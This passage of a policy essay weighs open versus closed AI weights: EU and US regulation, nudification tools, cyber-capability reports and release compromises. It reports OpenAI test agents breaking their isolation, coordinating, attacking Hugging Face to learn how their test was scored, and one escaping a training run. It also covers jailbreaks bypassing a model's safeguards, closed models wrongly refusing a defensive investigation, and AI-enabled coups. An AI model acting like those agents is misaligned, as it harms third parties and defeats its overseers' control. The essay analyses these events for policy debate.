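People who modify a general-purpose model generally take on its developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the compute used to train the original, according to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025). For Kimi K2.5, that would be about 1.9 × 10²⁴ operations, more than three times what OpenEuroLLM needed to train Prelude from scratch. The stranger and the volunteer would use far less. The threshold spares thousands of harmless hobbyists a lot of paperwork, but it depends on how much compute a change took rather than how dangerous the change was.

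The ban on "nudification" apps, which applies from 2 December 2026, is much closer to the colleague's case. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) added it to the Act, and it also covers child sexual abuse material. A provider may not put an AI system on the market if it is intended to make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider also may not market a system that lacks reasonable safeguards and foreseeably and repeatably makes such images without significant technical modification. A person or firm using a system breaks the ban only by using it to make such material.

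The swimwear firm is therefore the easiest to hold liable. It didn't intend to make nude pictures, but it could easily have foreseen them, and its app had no safeguards. The laboratory could argue that publishing weights alone doesn't put a system on the market, because the Act treats a model as a component of an AI system. It could also argue that the stranger made a significant modification, because the model refused until it was changed. The amendment's preamble mentions open-source releases when it discusses which corrective measures are reasonable, so legislators evidently expected the ban to cover some of them. But the text doesn't specify whether cheap retraining that removes a refusal counts as a significant modification.

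AlgorithmWatch (2026), a German non-profit, had warned in April that nobody can guarantee users won't get around a safeguard, and that holding providers liable for every conceivable use would cause serious problems. The requirement that safeguards be "reasonable and adequate" partly meets this objection. It also leaves courts and regulators to decide what an open developer could reasonably have done.

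The stranger clearly intended the harm, but the Act defines putting something on the market as a commercial activity, and an anonymous hobbyist may not be engaged in one. The Act probably doesn't cover the user either. The law firm Osborne Clarke (2026) reproduces the amended text, which exempts purely personal, non-professional activity from the duties of people who use AI systems. The user may still be liable under criminal law or for violating the colleague's right to her own image.

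Breaking the ban can cost up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). On the ban's first day, the Commission used a separate law on online platforms to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about such apps. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to a German think tank cited in UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. One day is too short to judge a ban, but Austria, Belgium and Croatia can do little to enforce it because they still had no regulator for the AI Act fifteen months after the deadline.

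The Act's rules for high-risk systems would matter more to a hospital that adapted an open model to help choose treatments. The hospital might count as the provider and have to show that the system was safe. The amendment generally requires suppliers to agree in writing what information and technical help they will give such a provider. It exempts people who offer open-source tools to the public, but not developers of general-purpose models. These rules will not help patients soon. As the digital rights group EDRi (2026) points out, the amendment postponed the main high-risk duties to December 2027 for many systems and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

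### Why American tests leave out open models

The US government has mostly asked developers to cooperate. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order inviting them to give officials access to their most capable models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, according to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026). In August, the White House told companies that this voluntary testing would not cover open-weight models, including Chinese ones, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026) adds that open models could still face review if their abilities leap, and that the White House did not intend to publish the framework.

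Officials may test a closed model, which its developer can withdraw, but not an open one, which nobody can recall. The administration wants to support American open-source AI, and a voluntary scheme could hardly have made Moonshot AI take part anyway. Once anyone can download an open model's weights, officials can test them without the developer's permission, but by then it is too late to prevent the release.

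Governments do test some open models. On 23 July, a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, the US testing centre CAISI and its British counterpart AISI published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (NIST, 2026). Hospitals and banks can use such assessments to learn what attackers may soon be able to do. But according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, officials had told CAISI in June to stop publishing them while the government carried out Trump's order. Defenders therefore can't count on seeing the next one.

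The US government has more power over American users than over Chinese developers. For example, the Commerce Department and the Navy have blocked DeepSeek on official devices. But the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that businesses across the American economy already used Chinese open-weight models, and that much of this use was hard to track. Rules about who may use a model have limited value when its use is hard to track.

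In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed that each company should have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and board oversight. Meta and Nvidia publish model weights, so the Accord covers some open developers, but no Chinese company signed it. The Accord doesn't legally require the signatories to change what they do, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*.

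None of these measures would help the colleague much. Another federal law, the Take It Down Act of 2025, makes it a crime to publish such pictures and requires social networks to remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. It applies to the user and the sites where the picture spreads, but not to the people who made the tool.

### Seven hundred agents with one owner

A closed developer should be easier to hold to account, because one company trains the model, runs it and keeps the records. The aftermath of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents shows how much this helps.

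OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents to test how well its models could exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and OpenAI unintentionally gave some of them impossible tasks. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the test was scored. One agent sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, and some of those agents passed parts of the work on to others.

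So many agents shared the work that it would be hard to say which of them caused the break-in. This hardly matters for assigning responsibility, because all of them belonged to OpenAI, whereas the people who handled the photo-editing model don't all belong to one organization.

OpenAI could also supply evidence that no victim would have. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attackers' actions from its own records, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, received about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. If a criminal had run an open model on rented machines, Hugging Face would still have had its records, but it might have had nothing to explain the attack and nobody to question.

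But OpenAI set the terms of METR's access. METR's two investigators and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety group, spent six days at the company. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine, which excluded a later incident in which agents compromised OpenAI's own systems. It could also remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. It stands by its conclusions and says OpenAI was forthcoming and twice invited the investigators back to see more data. But it also admits that, when editing the report, it considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators.

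That worry is sensible for an organisation that depends on invitations, and it is a good argument for having investigators who don't need permission, just as air-accident investigators don't need an airline's. According to The Decoder, METR itself has called for deeper independent investigations into why agents misbehave, which could take weeks or months.

### Whether being identifiable has made OpenAI accountable

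On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's law against unfair business practices. The complaint calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI chose to use a flawed environment to test models it knew were dangerous, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*.

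California says OpenAI had publicly reported 27 cases in which it lost control of agents, but told investigators about more than 80 during the investigation that led to the lawsuit. Not all of these were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations. Still, an anonymous publisher of a modified model would probably never have received investigators' questions.

California wants penalties of $2,500 against each defendant for every violation it proves, as well as any profits from the alleged misconduct, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each by the two named defendants, the penalties would total $400,000, a small sum for OpenAI, though the court could count violations quite differently. An order to test models more safely would probably change OpenAI's conduct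 more than the penalties would, and a court can enforce it because OpenAI controls its own tests.

OpenAI says it has improved its isolation and monitoring since July. California alleges that another agent escaped during a training run on 20 September. The company detected this within minutes, but the run continued for another two hours before staff intervened.

Because OpenAI could be identified, there has been an outside investigation, a fuller account of what went wrong and a lawsuit, though no judgment by early December. According to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), at least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users. Florida's lawsuit names OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally.

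Some open developers are identifiable too. California could sue an American laboratory that carelessly published a dangerous model, and the laboratory could have to pay. But while a court can order a closed developer to withdraw its model, it can only stop an open developer from distributing more copies. The court would also struggle to enforce either order against a company in China with no property in California.

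### Which link to bind

A requirement to test models before release applies to the laboratory, the only party in the chain that can still withhold the model. The tests Amodei proposes would cover cyber, biological and alignment risks, so the photo-editing model might pass without anyone checking whether it could be used to undress people in photos. The cost of testing is easier to justify for a model that could help someone attack a power grid than for every image editor.

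In a staged release, a laboratory could first offer the model through its own website and see what people ask for before publishing the weights. The non-profit AI Forensics did something similar with a fake image-editing tool on Hugging Face that recorded requests and produced nothing. The tool received more than a thousand requests in a week, according to The Next Web's *The EU is banning nudify apps*. Nearly three quarters were sexual, and 83% of those asked to undress someone in an uploaded photo. A laboratory that saw such requests could train a safer model or decide not to publish the weights.

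**Duties on hosts** would cover models whose makers nobody can find. When AI Forensics tested Hugging Face's nine most popular image-editing tools, seven undressed a woman in a picture on request. Only 3% of the tools it audited moderated their output. Defenders of open source reply that a host doesn't build these tools, and that the same reasoning would make GitHub responsible for everything its users do. This is a good defence of a site that stores millions of files, but a weaker one when the tool runs on the host's own machines, where the host could check each picture. *Hugging Face on EU radar over alleged AI-generated sexual abuse content* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that the Commission said in July it was examining the findings.

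A reasonable rule might require hosts to check images from the tools they run, and to remove harmful files when someone reports them, along with any compressed copies. Automatic matching could miss those copies because a compressed copy is a different file. Hosts could also verify the identity of everyone who publishes a model. That would make the stranger easier to find, but it would expose harmless developers who have good reasons to stay anonymous, and he could publish elsewhere.

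**Liability for deployers**, such as the swimwear firm, puts the cost on those who earn money from the harmful use and can prevent it most cheaply. It also leaves people free to publish and study models. But fines may not deter a small firm. Under the AI Act, a small firm's maximum fine is the lower of €35 million and 7% of turnover. If the swimwear firm had a turnover of €1 million, it could be fined at most €70,000. With a one in ten chance of being caught, it would expect to lose at most €7,000, which might be less than it earns from the app. Removing the app from stores and cutting off its payments would probably hurt the firm more. Compulsory insurance would help victims of a firm that goes bankrupt and give insurers a reason to ask about safeguards.

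**A compensation fund** would help when no one responsible can be found or can pay. Many countries already have funds for people injured by uninsured or untraced drivers. AI developers, hosts and large deployers could pay into one according to their revenue, whether their models were open or closed. Volunteers could be exempt. The fund could compensate the colleague straight away, help her get the pictures removed, and then recover the money from the firm or the user. If it couldn't recover anything, careful companies would be paying for careless ones, so it would need to charge more to companies whose products caused the most claims.

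The fund would have to be far larger to cover a cyberattack that closed a hundred hospitals. The stranger and the volunteer could never pay for that, and neither could many laboratories. For models that could do that much damage, compensation is a poor substitute for testing before release.

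## How the long-run outcomes compare

Courts and compensation funds can deal with harm only while a society still has working courts. Over decades, AI might also bring about changes that nobody can repair. Four possible futures cover most of what people hope for or fear:

- Lasting rule by a few: a government, company or small group uses AI to take control, and nobody can remove it.
- Widespread misuse: criminals, terrorists or hostile states use AI to do damage on a scale that societies struggle to survive.
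- Destructive competition: many powerful parties compete so hard that they neglect safety, fight one another, or hand over decisions to machines in order to keep up.
- A stable balance: many people and institutions have capable AI, none can dominate the rest, and they can still correct their mistakes.

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought openness would make a small group less likely to monopolise advanced AI, but could also tighten the race to build it. A developer that spends six months on safety can still finish first with a two-year lead, but not with a one-month lead. Bostrom was more positive about sharing safety techniques and developers' goals, because this seemed helpful in both the short and the long run.

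At the time, openness mostly meant publishing research and code. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, recalls objecting to OpenAI's original plan to be open. He expected AI to consist of algorithms that could leak, which would have let anyone run a leading laboratory. Few people who download a model today can afford to train a better one, so publishing weights may narrow the gap between competitors less than Bostrom feared, although they can still study a published model and train on its answers.

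### Taking power with fewer accomplices

People who wanted to seize a country have always needed soldiers, officials and engineers, some of whom might refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI could remove this obstacle by doing much of their work. A head of state could replace staff with AI systems that obey only one person. A developer could train secret loyalties into systems that an army later relies on. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that is far better than everyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

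Open weights help most against the risk that one group has sole access to the best AI. If anyone can download a model nearly as good as the one a company's leaders use in private, those leaders have only a small advantage. But a three-month lag between private and open models could matter much more if AI takes over most AI research. If developers then made a year's worth of today's progress every month, a model three months behind would be three years behind at today's pace.

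Outsiders can also test an open model for secret loyalties, though they might miss a well-hidden one. But open weights may do more harm than good when a leader wants perfectly obedient staff, because a government can retrain an open model on its own machines without any company's cooperation. Anthropic could argue with the Pentagon about mass surveillance and autonomous weapons because the Pentagon needed its cooperation.

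Open models can also help a government's opponents. A dissident who uses a closed service leaves records with a company, and a government may be able to demand them. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an essay in the Journal of Democracy, calls open models the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarianism. That seems too strong, since the police can download the same models and usually have more computing power.

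### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose power without anyone planning to take it from them, as *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to care what people want, and voting or striking might achieve less.

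Competition could push every organisation to replace people with AI. A hospital that wants to keep its doctors might lose its funding to a cheaper hospital that has replaced them. The doctors would still lose their influence even if both hospitals ran open models on their own machines, and cheap open models might even speed up the change. But people whose assistants work only for them could bargain and organise more effectively than people who depend on a company's assistant. Open weights would probably help some people protect their interests without stopping the trend.

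The table shows the most likely effects on each future.

| | Openness | Incentives | Fragmentation | Weak accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasting rule by a few | Less likely, while open models stay close to the best | More likely if developers stop publishing once they lead | More likely if no competitor gets enough compute | More likely, because leaders can use their best models in secret |
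| Widespread misuse | More likely, unless defenders gain more than attackers | More likely where companies profit from careless releases | More likely where nobody maintains older models | More likely, because attackers expect to escape punishment |
| Destructive competition | More likely if it shrinks the leaders' safety margin | More likely, because each developer fears falling behind | More likely if the parties can't agree on rules | More likely, because nobody can check the others' promises |
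| Stable balance | More likely if defenders keep up | More likely while several strong developers gain from publishing | More likely with a few strong, varied projects than with one or hundreds | Less likely |

Weak accountability makes all three bad futures more likely, so better outside checks are worth having whether or not developers publish weights. Openness has mixed effects. It is uncertain how much openness spreads power, because download records show many publishers but few original developers. How much it increases misuse depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it.

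### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

The July 2026 letter on Microsoft's website argues that defenders need models comparable to their attackers', and that many teams with open models can find and repair more flaws than a few companies can. The best example came just before the letter, when Hugging Face was investigating the break-in by OpenAI's agents. Closed models refused to help, so it turned to open ones. The safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable had misclassified the investigation as an attempted attack, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. *When guardrails go wrong*, an opinion piece from the education company DeepLearning.AI, calls the case a clear example of open models making cyber defence easier.

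The Hugging Face case shows that defenders can't always count on getting permission in an emergency. A closed developer could have avoided the problem by approving Hugging Face's security staff in advance, but a small hospital that didn't expect an attack might not have applied for approval.

Attackers also benefit from not needing permission. Joshua Saxe, who used to lead technical work on AI security at Meta, argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that attackers who used closed models risked exposing their methods and targets to the developer. He thinks this risk deterred many of them, and that GLM-5.2 gave them a capable model without it.

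Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, doubts that closed developers have much power over attackers. He argues in Tech Policy Press that a developer can cut off only its own customers, and that the people Amodei fears were never customers. But some apparently were, because CBS News reports that Anthropic found people using Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, banned their accounts and reported them. Krikorian is right that such people can move to an open model, but they may make mistakes before they do, and a closed developer has a chance of noticing.

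Defenders have some natural advantages in software. They can search their own code before attackers see it, and one fix can protect everyone who installs it. According to ChinaTalk's *cyber apocalypse now*, Saxe thinks AI has favoured defenders so far, although he expects states to retrain open models such as GLM and Kimi into powerful cyberweapons.

Biology may be different. In Anthropic's reply to the letter, Amodei worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials. Defenders would then have to develop a vaccine, manufacture it and give it to billions of people, which he expects to take years even in the best case. He points to Operation Warp Speed, the American COVID-19 vaccine programme.

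If he is right, giving both sides the same model would help the attacker more than the defender. The letter's argument about comparable models is about cybersecurity, so it doesn't address his point. Tests before release could show how much a model helps someone make a virus, but past epidemics are a better guide to how quickly countries can respond.

### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

GLM-5.3, which Z.ai published in August 2026, let people check their predictions about cyberattacks. In April, Anthropic had restricted its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, to trusted defenders because it could build complete attacks on software unaided. In the Anthropic report *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that anyone could now download a model with similar abilities.

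In attacks against a component of Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) describes another experiment, in which GLM-5.3 worked for about a day with less than an hour of a researcher's attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws in a browser and combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. The researchers reported the flaws to the browser's maintainers.

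Fasano and colleagues also found that simple methods bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. The same methods failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. This comparison is limited because other methods might work on Claude, and officials had learned of one for Fable in June. But once Anthropic learns of such a method, it can still block it for everyone, which Z.ai can no longer do for GLM-5.3.

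Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* was sceptical, pointing out that Anthropic sells closed models and was preparing to go public, that people commonly remove open models' safeguards, and that running GLM-5.3 at a useful speed takes enormous computing power. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to look for other evidence. The US testing centre CAISI had already called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model and put it about four months behind the best American models. A developer who blogs as jyn, in *a year to fix security*, also agreed with Anthropic's warning despite the company's financial motive.

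Computing costs may keep casual criminals from using the full model, but they are unlikely to stop a well-funded gang. Anthropic also tried a smaller version, GLM-5.3-Flash, which turned two known flaws into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human attention and $20.40 of computing at Z.ai's prices.

Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, says in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that everyone can see an open model's vulnerabilities, which also means people can fix them. Those fixes help a business that wants a secure model, but an attacker who prefers the unpatched version can keep using it.

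In early April, the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of Mythos. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights, Nathan Lambert, who tracks the use of open models, looked at how much harm had followed and saw little public evidence that much had changed. He concluded that the world would have been more or less fine if Mythos itself had leaked.

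A wave of serious security flaws followed, which some people called Black October. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (2026), Lambert largely stands by his view but admits he is nervous about it. He notes that finding a flaw is only one step in an attack. A criminal with the browser attack, for example, would still need to get people to visit the malicious page.

### Alexander's case for waiting

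In August, before this wave, Alexander had argued that people worried about AI should not campaign for an immediate ban on open weights. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Open models trail the best closed ones by about six months, so closed models give some warning of what is coming.
2. Governments hate paying to prevent disasters but react strongly, and sometimes excessively, after one has happened.
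3. It is therefore worth fighting for restrictions in advance only when waiting for the first disaster would be too late.
4. Misuse of open models would probably cause small disasters before large ones, and governments would act after the small ones.
5. A campaign for an early ban would use up a lot of political influence and probably fail, and it would give up real benefits if it succeeded.

Alexander reasons that AI will make bioterrorist attacks by human criminals twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. On Wikipedia's list of such attacks by people outside governments, the median number of deaths is zero. The first sign of AI's effect might therefore be an anthrax mailing that kills two people instead of one, and he expects governments to panic and ban everything at that point. He makes an exception for a superintelligent AI that tries to take over. It would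 be more patient and competent than human criminals and would hide its intentions until it was ready, so there might be no small disaster first.

He also thinks that open weights may be one of the easier ways for people to enter a future full of powerful AI as "free yeomen" rather than as a company's serfs, and that supporters of open weights deserve a chance to show that defenders can cope.

Events have supported the claim that closed models show people in advance what open models will later be able to do. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and defenders with access to it found more than 10,000 flaws in important software before GLM-5.3 followed in August. But the gap between closed and open models has not been as constant as Alexander suggests. AISI found that it had narrowed in cybersecurity since 2025, which makes the warning less useful.

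### When the small disaster doesn't come first

Alexander himself raises what he considers the strongest counterargument. He argues that because bioterrorism is so rare and AI improves so quickly, nobody may attempt an attack in the short time between AI making attacks twice as deadly and making them a thousand times as deadly.

Suppose, for illustration, that somebody attempts a biological attack once every two years on average, at random times, and that AI takes six months to get from the lower level to the higher one. The chance that nobody tries during those six months is about 78%, so there would usually be no small disaster to warn anyone. Alexander replies that AI would also make attacks more frequent. If it made them four times as frequent, the chance of no warning would fall to about 37%, which is still worrying. If progress were also slower, with two years between the levels, the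 chance would fall to about 2%.

His other reply is that hacking alone will get people's attention. Events in October 2026 partly tested this. The worst flaw was in PHP, which runs a large share of the world's websites, and it let attackers take over any machine running an unpatched version. Amazon reported that attackers were using the flaw four days before it was publicly disclosed, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *The Hackening*. Several teams had found the flaw with GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, so a ban on open weights would not have prevented its discovery.

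Mowshowitz wrote a little later, in *AI #192*, that friendly testers had carried out most of the important hacks, so there had been no major damage yet, though he didn't expect that to last. The October attacks clearly got people's attention, but they didn't stop Moonshot, a leading developer, from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, two weeks after the PHP repair. Alexander could fairly reply that the attacks hadn't been harmful enough to count as his first small disaster.

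### What a late ban would leave behind

Suppose terrorists take eight months to carry out the first deadly attack with an open model, and governments take another six to ban new releases. By then, developers will have published fourteen months' worth of stronger models, which the ban will not remove. People will also learn to get more out of these models through retraining and better tools, so the danger could keep growing after releases stop.

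Alexander's argument therefore holds only if societies can live permanently with every model published before the ban. This seems plausible for hacking, because companies can fix the flaws that the old models can exploit. It is much less plausible for biology if Amodei is right about how slowly people can defend themselves.

Which government reacts also matters, because an American ban wouldn't stop Chinese developers from publishing. In June, Ethan Mollick expected China not to want open models at the level of Mythos, but Z.ai published GLM-5.3 two months later. China might change its mind after a serious attack, especially one on its own people, but Alexander doesn't explain why it would do so in time.

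Governments may also respond badly to a disaster. AI as Normal Technology's *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* describes how little they did to prepare for pandemics. A 2019 report put the cost of adequate preparation at one or two dollars per person per year for most countries, yet even after COVID-19 governments funded only a fraction of what was necessary. This supports Alexander's view that governments neglect prevention, but it also shows that they may keep neglecting it after a disaster. They might still ban open weights quickly, because a ban costs little. The old models would remain in circulation, however, so people would mainly need better defences, which governments tend to underfund.

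Alexander makes a good case against spending political influence on a general ban now, but a weaker one for publishing a model that testers have found could help someone start a pandemic.

### How bad is rule by a few?

Even people who agree about the probabilities may disagree about openness, because they fear different outcomes. Suppose that without open release there is a 10% chance of lasting concentration of power and a 2% chance of catastrophic misuse. Open release changes these to 7% and 3%. All these numbers are invented. If C is how bad concentration would be and M is how bad the catastrophe would be, then:

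expected harm avoided = 0.03 × C

expected harm added = 0.01 × M

Open release is better if 0.03 × C is greater than 0.01 × M, that is, if concentration is more than a third as bad as the catastrophe. On these numbers, someone who thinks permanent dictatorship would be half as bad as a pandemic that kills a billion people should support open release.

Suppose critics are right that the companies with the most chips stay dominant anyway, so open release cuts the chance of concentration only to 9.5%. The harm avoided falls to 0.005 × C, and open release is better only if concentration is more than twice as bad as the catastrophe. The person in the example should now oppose open release, even though their values haven't changed. Much of the dispute is therefore about how well openness works, even when it sounds like a dispute about freedom and safety.

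The calculation leaves out destructive competition. Suppose open release also raises the chance of destructive competition by one percentage point, and that this would be as bad as the catastrophe. If open release cuts the chance of concentration from 10% to 7%, as in the original example, concentration would have to be more than two-thirds as bad as the catastrophe for open release to be better. Nobody knows any of these probabilities to within a percentage point, so the example can show which estimates matter most but can't settle whether open release is better.

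### Two mistakes that may be permanent

When people are unsure, they often prefer the choice they can undo. This seems to favour keeping weights closed, because a developer can still publish them next year but can't take them back once they are published. If waiting a year reveals that a model is dangerous, the delay will have been worthwhile.

But waiting keeps the choice open only if somebody is still free to make it later. A company or government with the only powerful AI could use the year to make its position permanent. In the past, dictators eventually died, lost the loyalty of their soldiers or ran out of money. An AI-run army wouldn't desert, and AI officials could keep following a dead ruler's instructions. Closed development could therefore be as irreversible as open release, although nobody can say exactly when it would become so.

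Open weights would do little to remove such a regime once it was in place. Somebody may have a leading model on a hard drive, but running it takes dozens of specialised chips, which the regime could seize. Open weights help mainly beforehand, by keeping many companies, countries and institutions capable enough to resist, so a country that wants this protection needs it in place before a dictator appears.

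The two dangers may also require action at different times. A model that can design a pandemic virus is dangerous from the day somebody downloads it, while power usually takes longer to entrench. Unless AI progress suddenly speeds up, delaying a model's open release by a few months would do little to entrench anyone's power but could prevent a great deal of misuse. A delay of many years might do more to entrench power than to prevent misuse.

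### Between publishing everything and publishing nothing

Developers have already tried some compromises. DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai tested GLM-5.3 with vetted security partners for two weeks before publishing its weights. OpenAI and Anthropic permanently require organisations to register before using their most capable hacking models. Many experts favour a staged release, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

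| Policy | Where it works best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish after a fixed delay | Software, where defenders can repair flaws in the meantime | A competitor may publish a similar model first |
| Publish only below a tested danger level | Biology, where defences take years | The best open models could fall far behind |
| Leave dangerous material out of the training data | Skills that most users don't need | People may add the material by retraining |
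| Give vetted organisations access to a closed model | Hospitals, researchers and security teams | Somebody decides who gets in |

A delay should give experts enough time to find the flaws and users enough time to install the repairs. Two weeks is unlikely to be enough for a hospital that tests every update before installing it. Very long delays may achieve less than expected, though, because other developers catch up. Lawfare notes that Kimi K2.5 came out about two months after the closed models it competed with on some cybersecurity tasks, but it was worse at finding and exploiting flaws.

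In biology, two more months would hardly help anyone prepare, so if a model fails a test, it makes more sense to withhold it until defences improve. Testers would need to retrain the model as an attacker would, and leave a margin for better methods that people might discover later. Models that resist tampering would make this easier, but Newsroom America reports a recent finding that no current technique withstands every attack.

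A fixed limit on how dangerous open models can be could gradually bring back the concentration of power that openness is supposed to prevent. Closed models would keep improving while open ones stayed just below the limit. After five years, the public might have an excellent model for writing hospital discharge letters, while a few companies had models that could run an economy. Governments could reduce this risk by raising the limit as defences improved, or by letting developers publish a strong model without its most dangerous biological knowledge. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing access to powerful systems among several independent institutions so that no small group has sole control. This would be especially important for models above the limit.

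A compromise might also appeal to people with different values. Suppose, again using invented probabilities, that delayed release cuts the chance of concentration from 10% to 8% and raises the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to only 2.4%. People who think concentration is less than a fifth as bad as the catastrophe should then prefer to keep the weights closed, and those who think it is more than three-fifths as bad should prefer immediate release. Everyone in between should prefer the delay.

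All these policies need cooperation from the few developers able to publish such models, including those in China. Z.ai's two-week delay suggests that at least one Chinese developer is willing to wait a little. A longer delay would cost it more, because customers might move to a competitor that hadn't waited, so the leading developers would probably have to agree on one.
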